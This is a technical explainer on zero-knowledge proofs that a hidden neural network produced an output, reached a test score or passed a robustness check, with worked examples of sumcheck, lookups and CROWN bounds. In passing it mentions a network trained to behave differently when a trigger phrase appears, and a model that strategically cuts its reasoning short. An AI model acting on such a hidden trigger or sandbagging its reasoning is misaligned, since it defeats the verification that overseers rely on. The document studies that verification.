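# Zero-knowledge proofs of safety properties of undisclosed neural networks

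## What does a zero-knowledge proof about a neural network say?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a citizen who proves to a benefits office that their income is below 30,000 dollars without revealing the income. In zkML, the application of such proofs to machine learning, the secret is usually a neural network.

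A neural network is a function that maps one list of numbers to another. The input $x$ might encode an image or a sentence, and the output $y$ might give a score for each label or each possible next word. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each sum. Training sets the weights, and a large model has billions of them. In the notation $f_W$, $f$ is the network's layout and $W$ is all of its weights. An owner may be willing to publish $f$ but is usually unwilling to publish $W$.

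The most obvious reason to keep $W$ secret is that anyone who has it has the product. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Certified but Private* that access to the weights helps attackers and can leak the training data. They give the example of a hospital whose model predicts patients' risk levels, where publishing the weights might expose health records that US law protects. A state has similar reasons for secrecy and more at stake, since a rival with a copy of $W$ could run the model itself and search for inputs that make it fail.

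### Commitment, proof and check

Suppose an owner has trained such a risk model, and an inspector wants to establish that its output $y$ on patient record $x$ is "high risk". The owner is the prover and the inspector is the verifier. The owner first publishes a commitment to the weights $W$, a short value $c$ that fixes the weights without revealing them. The commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can learn anything about $W$ from $c$, and binding, so that the owner cannot find different weights that match $c$. A cryptographic hash of the weights together with a long random number would work, but practical systems use commitments that are easier to calculate with.

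The owner then claims, "I know weights $W$ such that $c$ is a commitment to $W$ and $f_W(x) = y$." The inspector sees the public statement, which consists of $c$, $x$ and $y$. The witness is the private information that makes the statement true, here $W$ and every intermediate value between $x$ and $y$. The owner computes a proof from the statement and the witness, and the inspector runs a program that accepts or rejects it. Many current systems produce zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that need no exchange of messages, so the owner can send one as a file. The claim has to be about knowledge because some commitments hide $W$ so well that every possible $W$ is consistent with $c$. With those commitments, proving that suitable weights exist would not show that the owner knows them.

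Completeness means that the program accepts if the claim is true and the owner follows the procedure. Soundness protects against false claims. If the network returns "low risk", the owner has only a negligible probability of getting a proof of "high risk" accepted. Zero knowledge protects the owner, because the inspector learns that the output is $y$ and nothing more about $W$.

An example from the 1985 paper, unrelated to networks, shows how a proof can carry a chance of error and still convince. The prover wants to show that a number $a$ is not a square in arithmetic modulo $m$, where only remainders after division by $m$ count. In general, nobody knows a fast way to settle this without the prime factors of $m$. The verifier secretly flips a coin a hundred times. For each heads it sends a random square, and for each tails it sends $a$ times a random square. The prover has to name the result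 of every flip. If $a$ is not a square, the two kinds of number differ, and a prover who can recognise squares gets every flip right. If $a$ is a square, $a$ times a random square is also a random square, so the prover can only guess, and the probability of a hundred correct guesses is $2^{-100}$.

This protocol is complete and sound, but apparently not zero-knowledge. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, point out that a cheating verifier could send the number 42 and learn from the answer whether 42 is a square, which it may have been unable to work out alone. Their definition rules this out by requiring that whatever a verifier sees, even a cheating one, is something it could have computed itself from the fact that the statement is true. The 1985 paper compares the verifier to a crime reporter, for whom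 telephoning a police officer is not worthwhile if the reporter could have typed up the same conversation at home.

A proof without this property can leak $W$. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models, lacks this property. Each proof reveals some values from the computation, and closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. A popular chatbot answers that many requests in minutes, so the current system suits only models whose weights are already public.

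What "nothing else" means also depends on what the parties put into the public statement. The inspector learns $x$ and $y$ because they are part of the claim. In Zhong and colleagues' system, both sides know the network's layout. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for proving the replies of commercial language models, tries to hide depth and width as well and publishes only upper bounds on size. Song also found that if an honest owner sometimes fails to produce a proof, and the failures depend on hidden values inside the network, a missing proof reveals information about the model.

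Soundness is also weaker now than in the original 1985 definition, which holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. For the systems now in use, Zhong and colleagues define soundness to mean that no computationally bounded prover can forge a proof. This guarantee rests on assumptions about which calculations are infeasible. In Song's strictest setting, a provider that can query the source of the random challenges $2^{64}$ times has at most a $2^{-40}$ chance, less than one in a trillion, of getting a seriously non-compliant reply accepted.

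Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements that a computer can check quickly when given the right supporting data, called a witness. "This output came from $W$" is one such statement, because a computer given $W$ can run the network and compare the outputs. In principle, then, an owner can prove any fact about $W$ that an inspector with the weights could check quickly. The hard parts are finding such a check for the fact of interest and keeping the computation needed for the proof practical.

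### From a network to whole-number equations

Most proof systems work on an arithmetic circuit, a computation that consists entirely of additions and multiplications in a finite field. The field is the set of whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$, with arithmetic that wraps round at $p$ as a clock does at twelve. Each step of the computation becomes an equation, and a witness is valid if its numbers satisfy every equation. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write this as $C(x, w) = 0$, where $x$ is the public input and $w$ is the witness.

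The multiplications inside a network fit this format well, but the weights are fractions, which a finite field doesn't have. Quantisation gets around this by multiplying every number by a fixed scale, rounding it, and calculating with the resulting whole numbers. *Bionetta* (2025), a zkML system, gives the example of multiplying 0.2 by −0.3 with a scale of 32 and $p = 9967$.

- 0.2 × 32 = 6.4, which rounds to 6.
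- −0.3 × 32 = −9.6, which rounds to −10. Negative numbers occupy the top end of the field, so −10 becomes 9967 − 10 = 9957.
- 6 × 9957 = 59,742, which leaves 9907 after division by 9967. Read as a negative number, 9907 is −60.

Both factors were scaled by 32, so their product is scaled by 32 × 32 = 1024. Dividing −60 by 1024 gives about −0.059, while the exact answer is −0.06.

The scale grows with every multiplication and eventually exceeds the field size, so the circuit must periodically reduce it. With a scale of $2^{80}$, for example, a fifth power needs 400 bits, while a commonly used field has 254. In the example, reducing the scale means dividing −60 by 32 and rounding down, which field arithmetic cannot do directly. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution. The prover computes the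 quotient $q$ and the remainder $r$ outside the circuit and adds them to the witness. The circuit only checks that $-60 = 32q + r$ and that $r$ lies between 0 and 31. The correct values are $q = -2$ and $r = 4$, so the rescaled result is −2/32, or −0.0625.

Without the check on the remainder, the owner could pick $q = 100$ and $r = -3260$. The equation would still hold, but the value inside the network would change from −0.06 to 3.125. Checking $r$ alone is not enough, because of the wrap-around. With $q = 4670$ and the allowed remainder 5, 32 × 4670 + 5 = 149,445, which also leaves 9907 after division by 9967. So the circuit must also limit $q$ to a sensible range. Xue and colleagues stress that a malicious prover can assign any value to a step that no equation constrains, and a single unconstrained value early in a network can be enough to control the final output. Real systems make these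 range checks, and evaluate activation functions, with lookup arguments, which prove that every value in a list appears in an agreed table. For matrix multiplications, many use the sumcheck protocol, which checks a very large sum with a few random questions.

Quantisation also makes the proof apply to a whole-number copy of the network, which only approximately matches the original. Song objects that commercial services run their models in floating-point formats, and that the two versions diverge on long texts or when two candidate words are nearly tied. The owner of an honest service may then be unable to prove that a reply is genuine.

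### Outputs, scores and regions

The check in the circuit determines what an owner can assert about $W$. Claims about a network's behaviour fall into three main types, which differ mostly in how many inputs they cover.

An output claim is that the weights behind $c$ return $y$ on $x$, as in the running example. It covers a single input. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents research towards such proofs by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Users today cannot check which model answered their query. With such proofs, a provider could commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it, and a user could detect a routing service that had substituted another model or an attacker who had altered the text in transit. For a commercial language model, the full claim is longer than "$f_W(x) = y$". Song's version also includes the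 hidden instructions that the provider adds to a request, the model's hidden reasoning, and the rule for choosing each next word. It also has a tolerance, so at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the committed computation on every reply and still pass. Song chose that threshold to catch large-scale cheating, such as a switch to a smaller model, and a stricter one makes the proof slower.

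A true output claim does not by itself show whether $W$ is safe. A proof that $W$ produced instructions for making a nerve agent is as valid, and as easy for the owner to produce, as a proof that $W$ produced a refusal. The claim also covers only the input $x$. A network that answers $x$ harmlessly may have been trained to behave quite differently whenever a certain phrase appears. Song adds that the proof does not protect against a model that strategically cuts its own reasoning short, and does not show that anything the model fetched from an outside tool is true.

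A score claim covers a test set. For $n$ questions $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, the owner proves that

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : f_W(x_i) = y_i\,\} \;\geq\; s.$$

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built such proofs because outsiders otherwise have to trust the results a developer reports, including those of safety checks. Their method proves that the model produced its outputs over a dataset, and packages the proofs into an attestation that a model with fixed private weights reaches a stated score on public inputs. If the claim gives only the threshold $s$, the inspector need not learn which questions the network got wrong.

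The proof still covers a finite number of inputs, and any claim about other inputs is statistical. Suppose the inspector draws 3,000 questions at random after the owner has published $c$, and the network fails none of them. If its failure rate on questions of that kind were 0.1 per cent or more, the chance of this result would be at most 5 per cent. The order is essential because an owner who sees the questions before committing can train the network on them. The inference holds only for questions drawn in the same way, so it does not cover an attacker's questions.

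A region claim covers every input in a stated region, usually an infinite number. The standard example is local robustness, the property that every input within a stated distance of a given input receives the same classification. Zhong and colleagues write it as

$$f_t(x) \leq f_c(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon,$$

where the subscript $c$ stands for the label that the network gives to $x_0$ and $t$ for a rival label. In words: change each number in $x_0$ by up to $\varepsilon$, in any combination, and the rival label still does not overtake. Rounding the inputs to whole numbers makes the region finite but does not bring it within reach. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, where each pixel may move up to two brightness steps either way, the region contains $5^{784}$ images, or about $10^{548}$.

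An inspector who held the weights could not settle such a claim by running the network, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. $W$ alone is therefore not a sufficient witness, and the owner also needs a mathematical argument that covers the whole region at once. A robustness verifier is a program that searches for such an argument, and the circuit then checks the argument's steps using a finite number of equations. The claim holds even if an adversary chooses the input, provided the input stays inside the region. Local robustness does not imply that the label is correct. If the network wrongly rates a patient as low risk, local robustness guarantees the same mistake for every similar patient.

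Output, score and region claims all refer to the commitment $c$, so an inspector can combine them. If the owner has proved a score for the weights behind $c$, and a reply later arrives with a proof that the weights behind $c$ produced it, the inspector knows that the reply came from the same weights that were scored.

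## How is one output of a hidden model proved?

To prove that a hidden model produced a given output, the owner commits to the weights, runs the model, records every intermediate value, proves that each layer computed its output correctly, and combines the layer proofs. The inspector then checks the combined proof without rerunning the model.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes these steps for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of similar layers. Let $h_0$ be the input as a table of numbers, and $h_\ell$ the values that leave layer $\ell$. The owner runs the layers in order and publishes a commitment $c_\ell$ to each $h_\ell$. For every layer, the owner then proves knowledge of weights $W_\ell$ and values $h_{\ell-1}$ and $h_\ell$ that match the published commitments, such that layer $\ell$ with weights $W_\ell$ turns $h_{\ell-1}$ into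 $h_\ell$. The owner needs to commit to the weights only once. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues), a proof system for the small language model GPT-2, reuses that commitment for all users and makes fresh commitments only to the values that depend on the input.

The run has to use the whole-number copy of the network. In *Sable*, the copy of an open model with 32 billion weights has the same most likely next word as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text, so the owner has to generate replies with the copy for the proofs to match them.

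A language model writes its reply one word at a time, but a proof can cover the finished reply in a single pass. Each position depends only on the text before it, so one pass over the prompt and reply yields the scores used to choose every word. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) certifies the finished sequence for this reason. A circuit for the word-by-word loop would either grow with the square of the text's length or need a computationally intensive model of computer memory. The claim must also include the rule for when a reply ends, or the first half of a valid reply would pass as a complete one. If the model picks words at random, a number chosen by the inspector must help determine the random draws. Otherwise, the owner could choose draws that favour a convenient answer.

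While the model runs, its owner records a trace of the computation. In *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026), each entry holds the type of operation, the values it read and the value it wrote. Traces get very long. In Sable, one text of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) produces about 600 billion committed numbers. Almost all the ingenuity in these systems goes into checking such a trace without looking at each number separately.

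### Matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a layer multiplies a matrix of incoming values $A$ by a matrix of weights $B$ to give a matrix $C$. For two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, the usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications, and a circuit that repeated them would be enormous. Freivalds' check, which takes its name from the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, tests a claimed product with about 50 million. The verifier picks a random list of numbers $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. Take

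$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},\quad r=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $Br = (5+12,\ 7+16) = (17, 23)$, and $A(Br) = (17+46,\ 51+92) = (63, 143)$. The vector $Cr = (19+44,\ 43+100) = (63, 143)$ is the same, and the verifier never multiplied $A$ by $B$.

If the owner replaces the first row of $C$ with $(21, 21)$, the check still passes, because $21 + 42 = 63$. This works only because the second entry of $r$ is twice the first. If the verifier draws both entries at random from a field of $p$ elements, the chance of that is $1/p$. Any wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. Some row of $AB - C$ must contain a non-zero number, and for any given values of the other entries of $r$, only one value of the entry that multiplies that number makes the row's result zero. Sable uses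 a prime $p$ of about 2.1 billion, so a false product passes with probability at most about 1 in 2.1 billion. The bound holds only if the owner fixes $C$ before learning $r$.

Freivalds' check works when the inspector can read all three matrices. Here $B$ holds the hidden weights, and $A$ and $C$ are usually hidden too, because they come from the middle of the network. The sumcheck protocol moves the work to the owner, so the inspector only has to confirm one number from each matrix.

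It starts by extending each matrix beyond its own rows and columns. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and define

$$\tilde C(x,y) = (1-x)(1-y)\,C_{00} + (1-x)\,y\,C_{01} + x(1-y)\,C_{10} + xy\,C_{11}.$$

When $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, this formula returns an entry of $C$. Anywhere else it returns a mixture of all four. Matrix multiplication carries over to the mixtures:

$$\tilde C(x,y) = \sum_{k} \tilde A(x,k)\,\tilde B(k,y).$$

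The inspector picks a random point, say $x=2$ and $y=3$, and the exchange runs as follows.

1. The owner states that $\tilde C(2,3) = 38 - 66 - 172 + 300 = 100$.
2. The sum on the right has two terms, $5 \times 8$ for $k=0$ and $6 \times 10$ for $k=1$. The owner draws a straight line through 5 and 6 and another through 8 and 10, multiplies them, and sends the result, $g(t) = (5+t)(8+2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t^2$.
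3. The inspector checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100$, picks a random $t$, say 4, and computes $g(4) = 144$.
4. The owner shows that $\tilde A(2,4) = 9$ and $\tilde B(4,3) = 16$, and the inspector checks that $9 \times 16 = 144$.

The 16 in the last step is a weighted sum of all the entries of $B$. Proof systems use a polynomial commitment, a kind of commitment that lets the owner prove one such sum while keeping the entries secret. If the first statement was false, the owner has to send a wrong $g$ in step 2 to pass the first test in step 3. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random $t$ reveals that $g$ is wrong except with probability at most $2/p$.

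Matrices in real models need more rounds, one for each halving of the sum. GPT-2 has weight matrices with 768 rows. Qu and colleagues pad them with zeros to 1,024 rows, which is $2^{10}$, so the sum takes ten rounds and the total error is at most $20/p$.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) uses an alternative to sumcheck. It weights the entries of $C$ by powers of one random number $z$, adds them up, and checks that total against one computed from $A$ and $B$. With $z=2$ the total is $19 + 2\times22 + 4\times43 + 8\times50 = 635$. The circuit gets the same number from weighted sums of the columns of $A$ and the rows of $B$, as $13\times17 + 18\times23$.

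### Activation functions, softmax and rescaling

Between the matrix steps, a network applies functions that cannot be written directly as additions and multiplications. The activation function ReLU returns $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, which a transformer uses to set how much each word draws on each earlier word. Rescaling divides and rounds after a multiplication, as in the example of −60 divided by 32.

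A lookup argument handles such steps with a table. For ReLU on 8-bit numbers, the two sides agree on 256 rows, each with an input and its correct output, such as $(83, 83)$ and $(-45, 0)$. The owner proves that every input–output pair in the trace occurs in the table.

Sable uses a method called LogUp for this. The owner commits to the list of values $a_i$ and to a count $m(v)$ of how often each table entry $v$ occurs in it. The inspector picks a random $Z$, and the owner proves that

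$$\sum_i \frac{1}{Z-a_i} = \sum_{v} \frac{m(v)}{Z-v}.$$

If the table is 0, 1, 2, 3 and the list is 2, 3, 2, both sides at $Z=10$ equal $\tfrac18+\tfrac17+\tfrac18 = \tfrac{11}{28}$. If the list contained a 5, the left side would include the term $1/(Z-5)$. No choice of counts on the right can reproduce that term, so the two sides would differ at almost every $Z$. For pairs, the protocol first combines input $q$ and output $v$ into one number, $q + \beta v$, where $\beta$ is random.

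The method misses a false value that appears exactly $p$ times, because numbers in the field wrap round at $p$. If the false value is 5, for example, its $p$ copies add up to $p/(Z-5)$, which is zero. Sable's long text needs about 700 billion lookups in a field of 2.1 billion elements, so the system splits them into batches of at most $2^{30}$, each with its own counts.

The inspector also has to get the table from someone other than the owner. An owner who supplied it could add the row $(83, 0)$, and every later proof would be valid but about a different network.

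Tables grow quickly with the size of the numbers. One that covers every pair of 64-bit inputs would have $2^{128}$ rows. Benno and colleagues avoid writing such tables out by cutting each input into pieces. Take 83, which is 0101 0011 in binary. The high half is 5, the low half is 3, and $83 = 5\times16+3$. ReLU depends on the sign, and the sign bit $b$ is part of the high half, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = (1-b)\cdot 16\,x_{\text{high}} + (1-b)\cdot x_{\text{low}}.$$

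Every factor depends on one half only, so tables of 16 rows can replace the table of 256.

Division, which softmax needs, works differently. Qu and colleagues let the owner supply the rounded answer and have the circuit check it with an inequality. Take three scores that lie 0, 1 and 2 below the largest score in their row. A lookup table of exponentials, scaled by 1,000, gives 1000, 368 and 135, which add up to 1503. The first share is $1000/1503$, or 665 in thousandths. The circuit confirms the 665 by checking that

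$$1503\times(2\times665-1) \;\leq\; 2\times1000\times1000 \;<\; 1503\times(2\times665+1),$$

that is, $1{,}997{,}487 \leq 2{,}000{,}000 < 2{,}000{,}493$. No other whole number satisfies both halves, so the owner cannot supply 666. To prove an inequality, the owner shows that the gap between its two sides appears in a table of the allowed gaps. The earlier check that a remainder lies between 0 and 31 is the same thing with a table of 32 rows. Square roots, which the network needs when it normalises a row of numbers, reduce to an inequality in the same way.

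Matrix steps take up most of the work in ordinary computing, but designers of proof systems have spent much of their effort on the steps in between. Sumcheck reduces a matrix product of any size to a few random tests, while every activation, exponential and rounding needs its own lookup. Qu and colleagues report that one earlier system needed thousands of relations for a single division or exponential. Even in their own optimised system, lookups accounted for more than half of the proving time. They reduce this mainly by rounding less often. To compute the standard deviation of a row of numbers, earlier systems rounded the mean, then the variance, then the square root, and checked each rounding. Qu and colleagues substitute the formulas into one another and check a single inequality, which never makes the rounding error worse. The same method nearly halves the number of rounding checks in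 GPT-2's activation and normalisation steps.

Jolt Atlas is built around lookups, and DeepProve combines them with sumcheck for all the operations of GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3. Sable describes lookup tables for these steps in Anthropic's FlashProve too.

A smaller table can reduce accuracy. Wang's tables in NanoZK have 65,536 rows and reproduce GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with an average error of 0.026 per cent. To fit some activation functions into a table of that size, Benno and colleagues divide the inputs by 4 without correcting for it afterwards. They measured output differences of up to 55 units on a scale of 128 and consider that acceptable for most tasks, but it is a large change to a single value. The proof then holds for the altered network, so an owner who tested the original would have to repeat the tests on the altered one.

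### From layer proofs to one file

Even if the proof for each layer is correct, the owner could have proved layer 1 on one text and layer 2 on another. In NanoZK, the inspector therefore checks that the commitment to each layer's output is also the commitment to the next layer's input, that every layer proof refers to the same $c$, and that the last commitment matches $y$. Sumcheck systems such as Sable can link layers without this chain of commitments. Step 4 of the exchange above left a claim about $A$, which comes from the previous layer. The next sumcheck starts from that claim, and the process repeats back through the network until the remaining claim is about the input, which the inspector can check directly. Yunxiao Wang instead merges proofs in pairs. A circuit runs the verifier's program on two proofs, and the owner proves that the program accepted both. Repeating this leaves a single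 proof for the whole run.

An inspector short of time might check only some layers. Wang proposes a score for identifying the layers where errors matter most, but the score does not improve soundness, because an owner who can predict which layers the inspector will skip can cheat in those layers.

So far, the inspector has asked random questions and waited for answers. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes this exchange. Whenever the protocol calls for a random number, the owner computes it as a cryptographic hash of everything that precedes it, including the public statement, the commitments and all earlier answers. The owner then sends a file containing the commitments and the answers. The inspector recomputes the hashes to get the same questions, then checks the answers as before. A Sable proof involves about a million such questions.

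Freivalds' check depends on the owner committing to $C$ before computing $r$, and the hash enforces that order. If the owner then changes the first row of $C$ to $(21, 21)$ to suit $r = (1, 2)$, the commitment and the hash change, and so does $r$. Any value that the designers forget to include in the hash lacks this protection.

The transform also weakens the guarantee in one respect, because the owner can now use the hash function to test billions of false matrices in private and send only one that passes. A one-in-2.1-billion chance of success is a good defence against a single attempt, but not against billions. Sable therefore keeps its data in the small field but draws its sumcheck questions from a larger one with about $2^{124}$ elements. Its overall error is $2^{-103}$ per attempt, so an owner who makes $2^{60}$ attempts succeeds with probability at most $2^{-43}$.

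In return, anyone can check the file at any later time. Qu and colleagues contrast this with a family of interactive systems that exchange gigabytes of data with one verifier and cannot be converted this way.

The file is not yet zero-knowledge, because the coefficients the owner sent in the sumcheck example (40, 18 and 2) depend on the hidden entries of $A$ and $B$. Benno and colleagues have the owner send commitments to the coefficients instead. The owner then uses a small extra circuit to prove that the committed numbers would pass the inspector's tests, and blends them with random values so that the opened result reveals nothing. Qu and colleagues present their protocol without this protection and note that random masks could add it.

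### What the verifier still learns

The public statement normally contains the input, but NanoZK can keep it private, so that an auditor sees only a commitment to it. NanoZK's secrecy argument assumes that the values inside the network are hard to guess, because anyone who guesses a hashed value correctly can confirm the guess. The owner always sees the input, because the owner runs the model, so an inspector with a secret test question has to disclose it to the owner to get a proof about it.

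The larger disclosure is the architecture. In most systems, the inspector's program needs a description of the network's operations, their order and the sizes of the matrices involved. Even without that description, the proof would reveal much of this information. Ten sumcheck rounds imply a matrix with between 513 and 1,024 rows, and a NanoZK file contains separate proofs for each layer, so anyone can count the layers.

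Commercial providers treat these details as secrets. Song says a proof should hide the model's depth and width, its number format, and whether it sends each word through only a few of many sub-networks, and which ones. The proof's size and arrival time must not depend on any of these either. Song's system does not yet hide everything on this list. For ordinary networks, its public profile still reveals the rough dimensions, and Song leaves hiding the type of architecture to later work.

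Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, set out to hide the architecture completely. They describe a network as a graph of elementary matrix operations, with arrows showing which result feeds which operation. The owner works from the output back to the inputs, reducing the claim about each operation to claims about the operations that feed it. These claims have the same format for every kind of operation, linear or not. Together, the reductions form a proof. The owner then produces a second proof that the first is valid, and gives the inspector only the second, which does not reveal the graph. For $M$ operations on matrices with $n$ rows and columns, the size of this second proof grows with $\log(Mn)$, so its length reveals little more than a rough upper limit on the network's size.

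When the architecture is also hidden, the inspector no longer knows that $W$ belongs to a network of a stated form, only that some fixed sequence of matrix operations produced $y$. Any limit on the network's size or type then needs a separate proof.

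## How can an owner prove that a robustness check accepted a hidden network?

The owner runs a robustness verifier on the network, then proves that the verifier's calculation is correct without revealing the weights. The verifier is needed because the network's own computation from input to output establishes only a single output, not local robustness. PANDA, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, produces such proofs for a verifier called CROWN.

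### The lowest margin in a box

Local robustness requires that no rival label $t$ overtakes the label $c$ of $x_0$ when each input number moves by up to $\varepsilon$. The allowed inputs form a box of radius $\varepsilon$ centred on $x_0$. The owner must prove that the margin $g_t(x) = f_c(x) - f_t(x)$ is never negative in the box for any rival $t$. Because the box contains $x_0$, this also proves that the network gives $x_0$ the label $c$, apart from ties, so the owner doesn't need a separate output proof.

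Computing the lowest margin exactly is practical only for small networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that finding the smallest change that alters a ReLU network's label is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Reluplex, an exact solver, can take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN as a faster alternative. It computes a number that provably lies at or below the lowest margin, which took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. If the number is zero or more, the network is robust in that box. If it is negative, the network may or may not be robust there.

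### Bounding a network with straight lines

Let $z^{(k)}$ be the sums that layer $k$ computes, and $h^{(k)} = \sigma(z^{(k)})$ the values after the activation function $\sigma$. Then

$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)},$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the input $x$. Without activation functions, the margin would be one linear formula in $x$, and its lowest value in the box would be easy to find, since each input number could go to whichever end of its range lowers the result. CROWN gets back to this easy case by enclosing the activation function at each neuron between two straight lines. The lines have to be correct only over the range $[l, u]$ of sums that the neuron can receive while $x$ stays in the box.

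The lines in each layer depend on that layer's ranges, which depend on the lines in all earlier layers. CROWN therefore works forward one layer at a time, finding each layer's ranges with a backward pass to the input. It computes an upper bound on one sum in layer $k$ as follows.

1. Write the sum as a weighted total of the values $h^{(k-1)}$.
2. Replace each value with one of its two lines, using the upper line if the value's weight is positive and the lower line if it is negative. This gives a formula in the sums $z^{(k-1)}$.
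3. Replace each of those sums with its own weighted total of the values one layer further back, and return to step 2 until only input numbers remain.
4. Set each input number to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom if it is negative.

For a lower bound, the two lines swap roles. At the last layer, the pass starts from the margin instead of a single sum. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, the work grows as $m^2n^3$, whereas exact solvers can need exponential time.

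For a ReLU neuron whose range crosses zero, the upper line joins the points on the ReLU curve at $l$ and $u$. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $a$ between 0 and 1 makes it valid. Zhang and colleagues take $a = 1$ when $u \geq |l|$ and $a = 0$ otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the lower line and the curve.

### Two small cases

Take a network with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, so that $x_0 = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and two identical neurons, $h_1 = h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$. The sum $z = x - 0.5$ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The upper line is $0.5z + 0.25$, which equals $0.5x$. Since $u = |l|$, the lower line has slope 1 and equals $x - 0.5$. For each neuron, then,

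$$x - 0.5 \;\leq\; h \;\leq\; 0.5x.$$

Suppose the margin is $1 - h_1$. The weight of $h_1$ is negative, so a lower bound on the margin uses the upper line, which gives $1 - h_1 \geq 1 - 0.5x$. The right-hand side is lowest at $x = 1$, where it equals 0.5. CROWN certifies the claim, and here 0.5 is also the true minimum.

Now suppose that the margin is $0.4 - h_1 + h_2$. The two neurons are identical, so the margin is 0.4 at every input and the network is robust. CROWN replaces $h_1$ with its upper line and $h_2$ with its lower line:

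$$0.4 - h_1 + h_2 \;\geq\; 0.4 - 0.5x + (x - 0.5) \;=\; 0.5x - 0.1.$$

At $x = 0$ this is −0.1, so CROWN fails to certify the network even though it is robust. The error comes from treating the neurons separately, which ignores that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal. At $x = 0$ the lower line puts $h_2$ at −0.5, a value that a ReLU never outputs.

A robustness verifier with this weakness is incomplete. Its certificates are correct, but failing to produce one is not evidence that the network is fragile. Changing the slope of the lower line for $h_2$ from 1 to 0.5 can fix the failure here. The line becomes $0.5x - 0.25$, the terms in $x$ cancel, and the bound rises to 0.15, which is enough to certify. If the constant in the margin were 0.2 instead of 0.4, no slope would be enough, since the best possible bound would be −0.05. The verifier could then split the range at $x = 0.5$, where both neurons'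 inputs are zero. Both neurons output 0 for $x \leq 0.5$ and $x - 0.5$ for $x \geq 0.5$, so the lines are exact on each half and the bound equals the true margin.

Modern verifiers do both. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that first place went to α,β-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent and splits ranges by a search called branch and bound. The competition awards a tool 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives it nothing for no answer, and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer.

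### Proving the certificate instead of the search

In Zhong and colleagues' PANDA, the owner runs a whole-number version of CROWN in the ordinary way and keeps a transcript of every coefficient, range and line in every pass. The owner then commits to the weights and the transcript, and proves that each entry follows correctly from the others. This avoids writing the whole CROWN program as an arithmetic circuit, which would have to repeat the search for good lines at every neuron.

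This works because the bound holds for any valid lines. An owner who picks a poor line only weakens their own bound. For $0.4 - h_1 + h_2$, the owner could try a thousand slopes in private and keep 0.5, and the proof would only have to show that the chosen slope is between 0 and 1.

The tools for proving single outputs are enough for most entries in the transcript. A sumcheck-based protocol proves the matrix products in steps 1 and 3. Step 2 separates positive from negative coefficients, and since the positive part of a number is its ReLU, a lookup in a ReLU table proves the separation. Range checks prove that the rounding is correct and that the final bound meets the claim. When a value appears in more than one step, the steps share a commitment or the owner proves the copies equal. Otherwise the owner could justify a line over a narrow range and then apply it over a wide one. The inspector's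 program uses the network's layout to determine which proofs the file should contain, and rejects the file if any are missing.

The public statement consists of $x_0$, $\varepsilon$, the layout, the commitments and the claim, which has the form $C f(x) \leq u$ for a public matrix $C$ and list of limits $u$. For local robustness, each row of $C$ subtracts the score of $c$ from the score of one rival, and each limit is zero. Other rows would express other claims, for example that the score for a particular action never exceeds 0.1 in the box.

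### Checking a line against a curve

Showing that the lines are valid requires a new kind of proof. An upper line must lie on or above the activation function at every point between $l$ and $u$, and testing individual points leaves the points between them unchecked.

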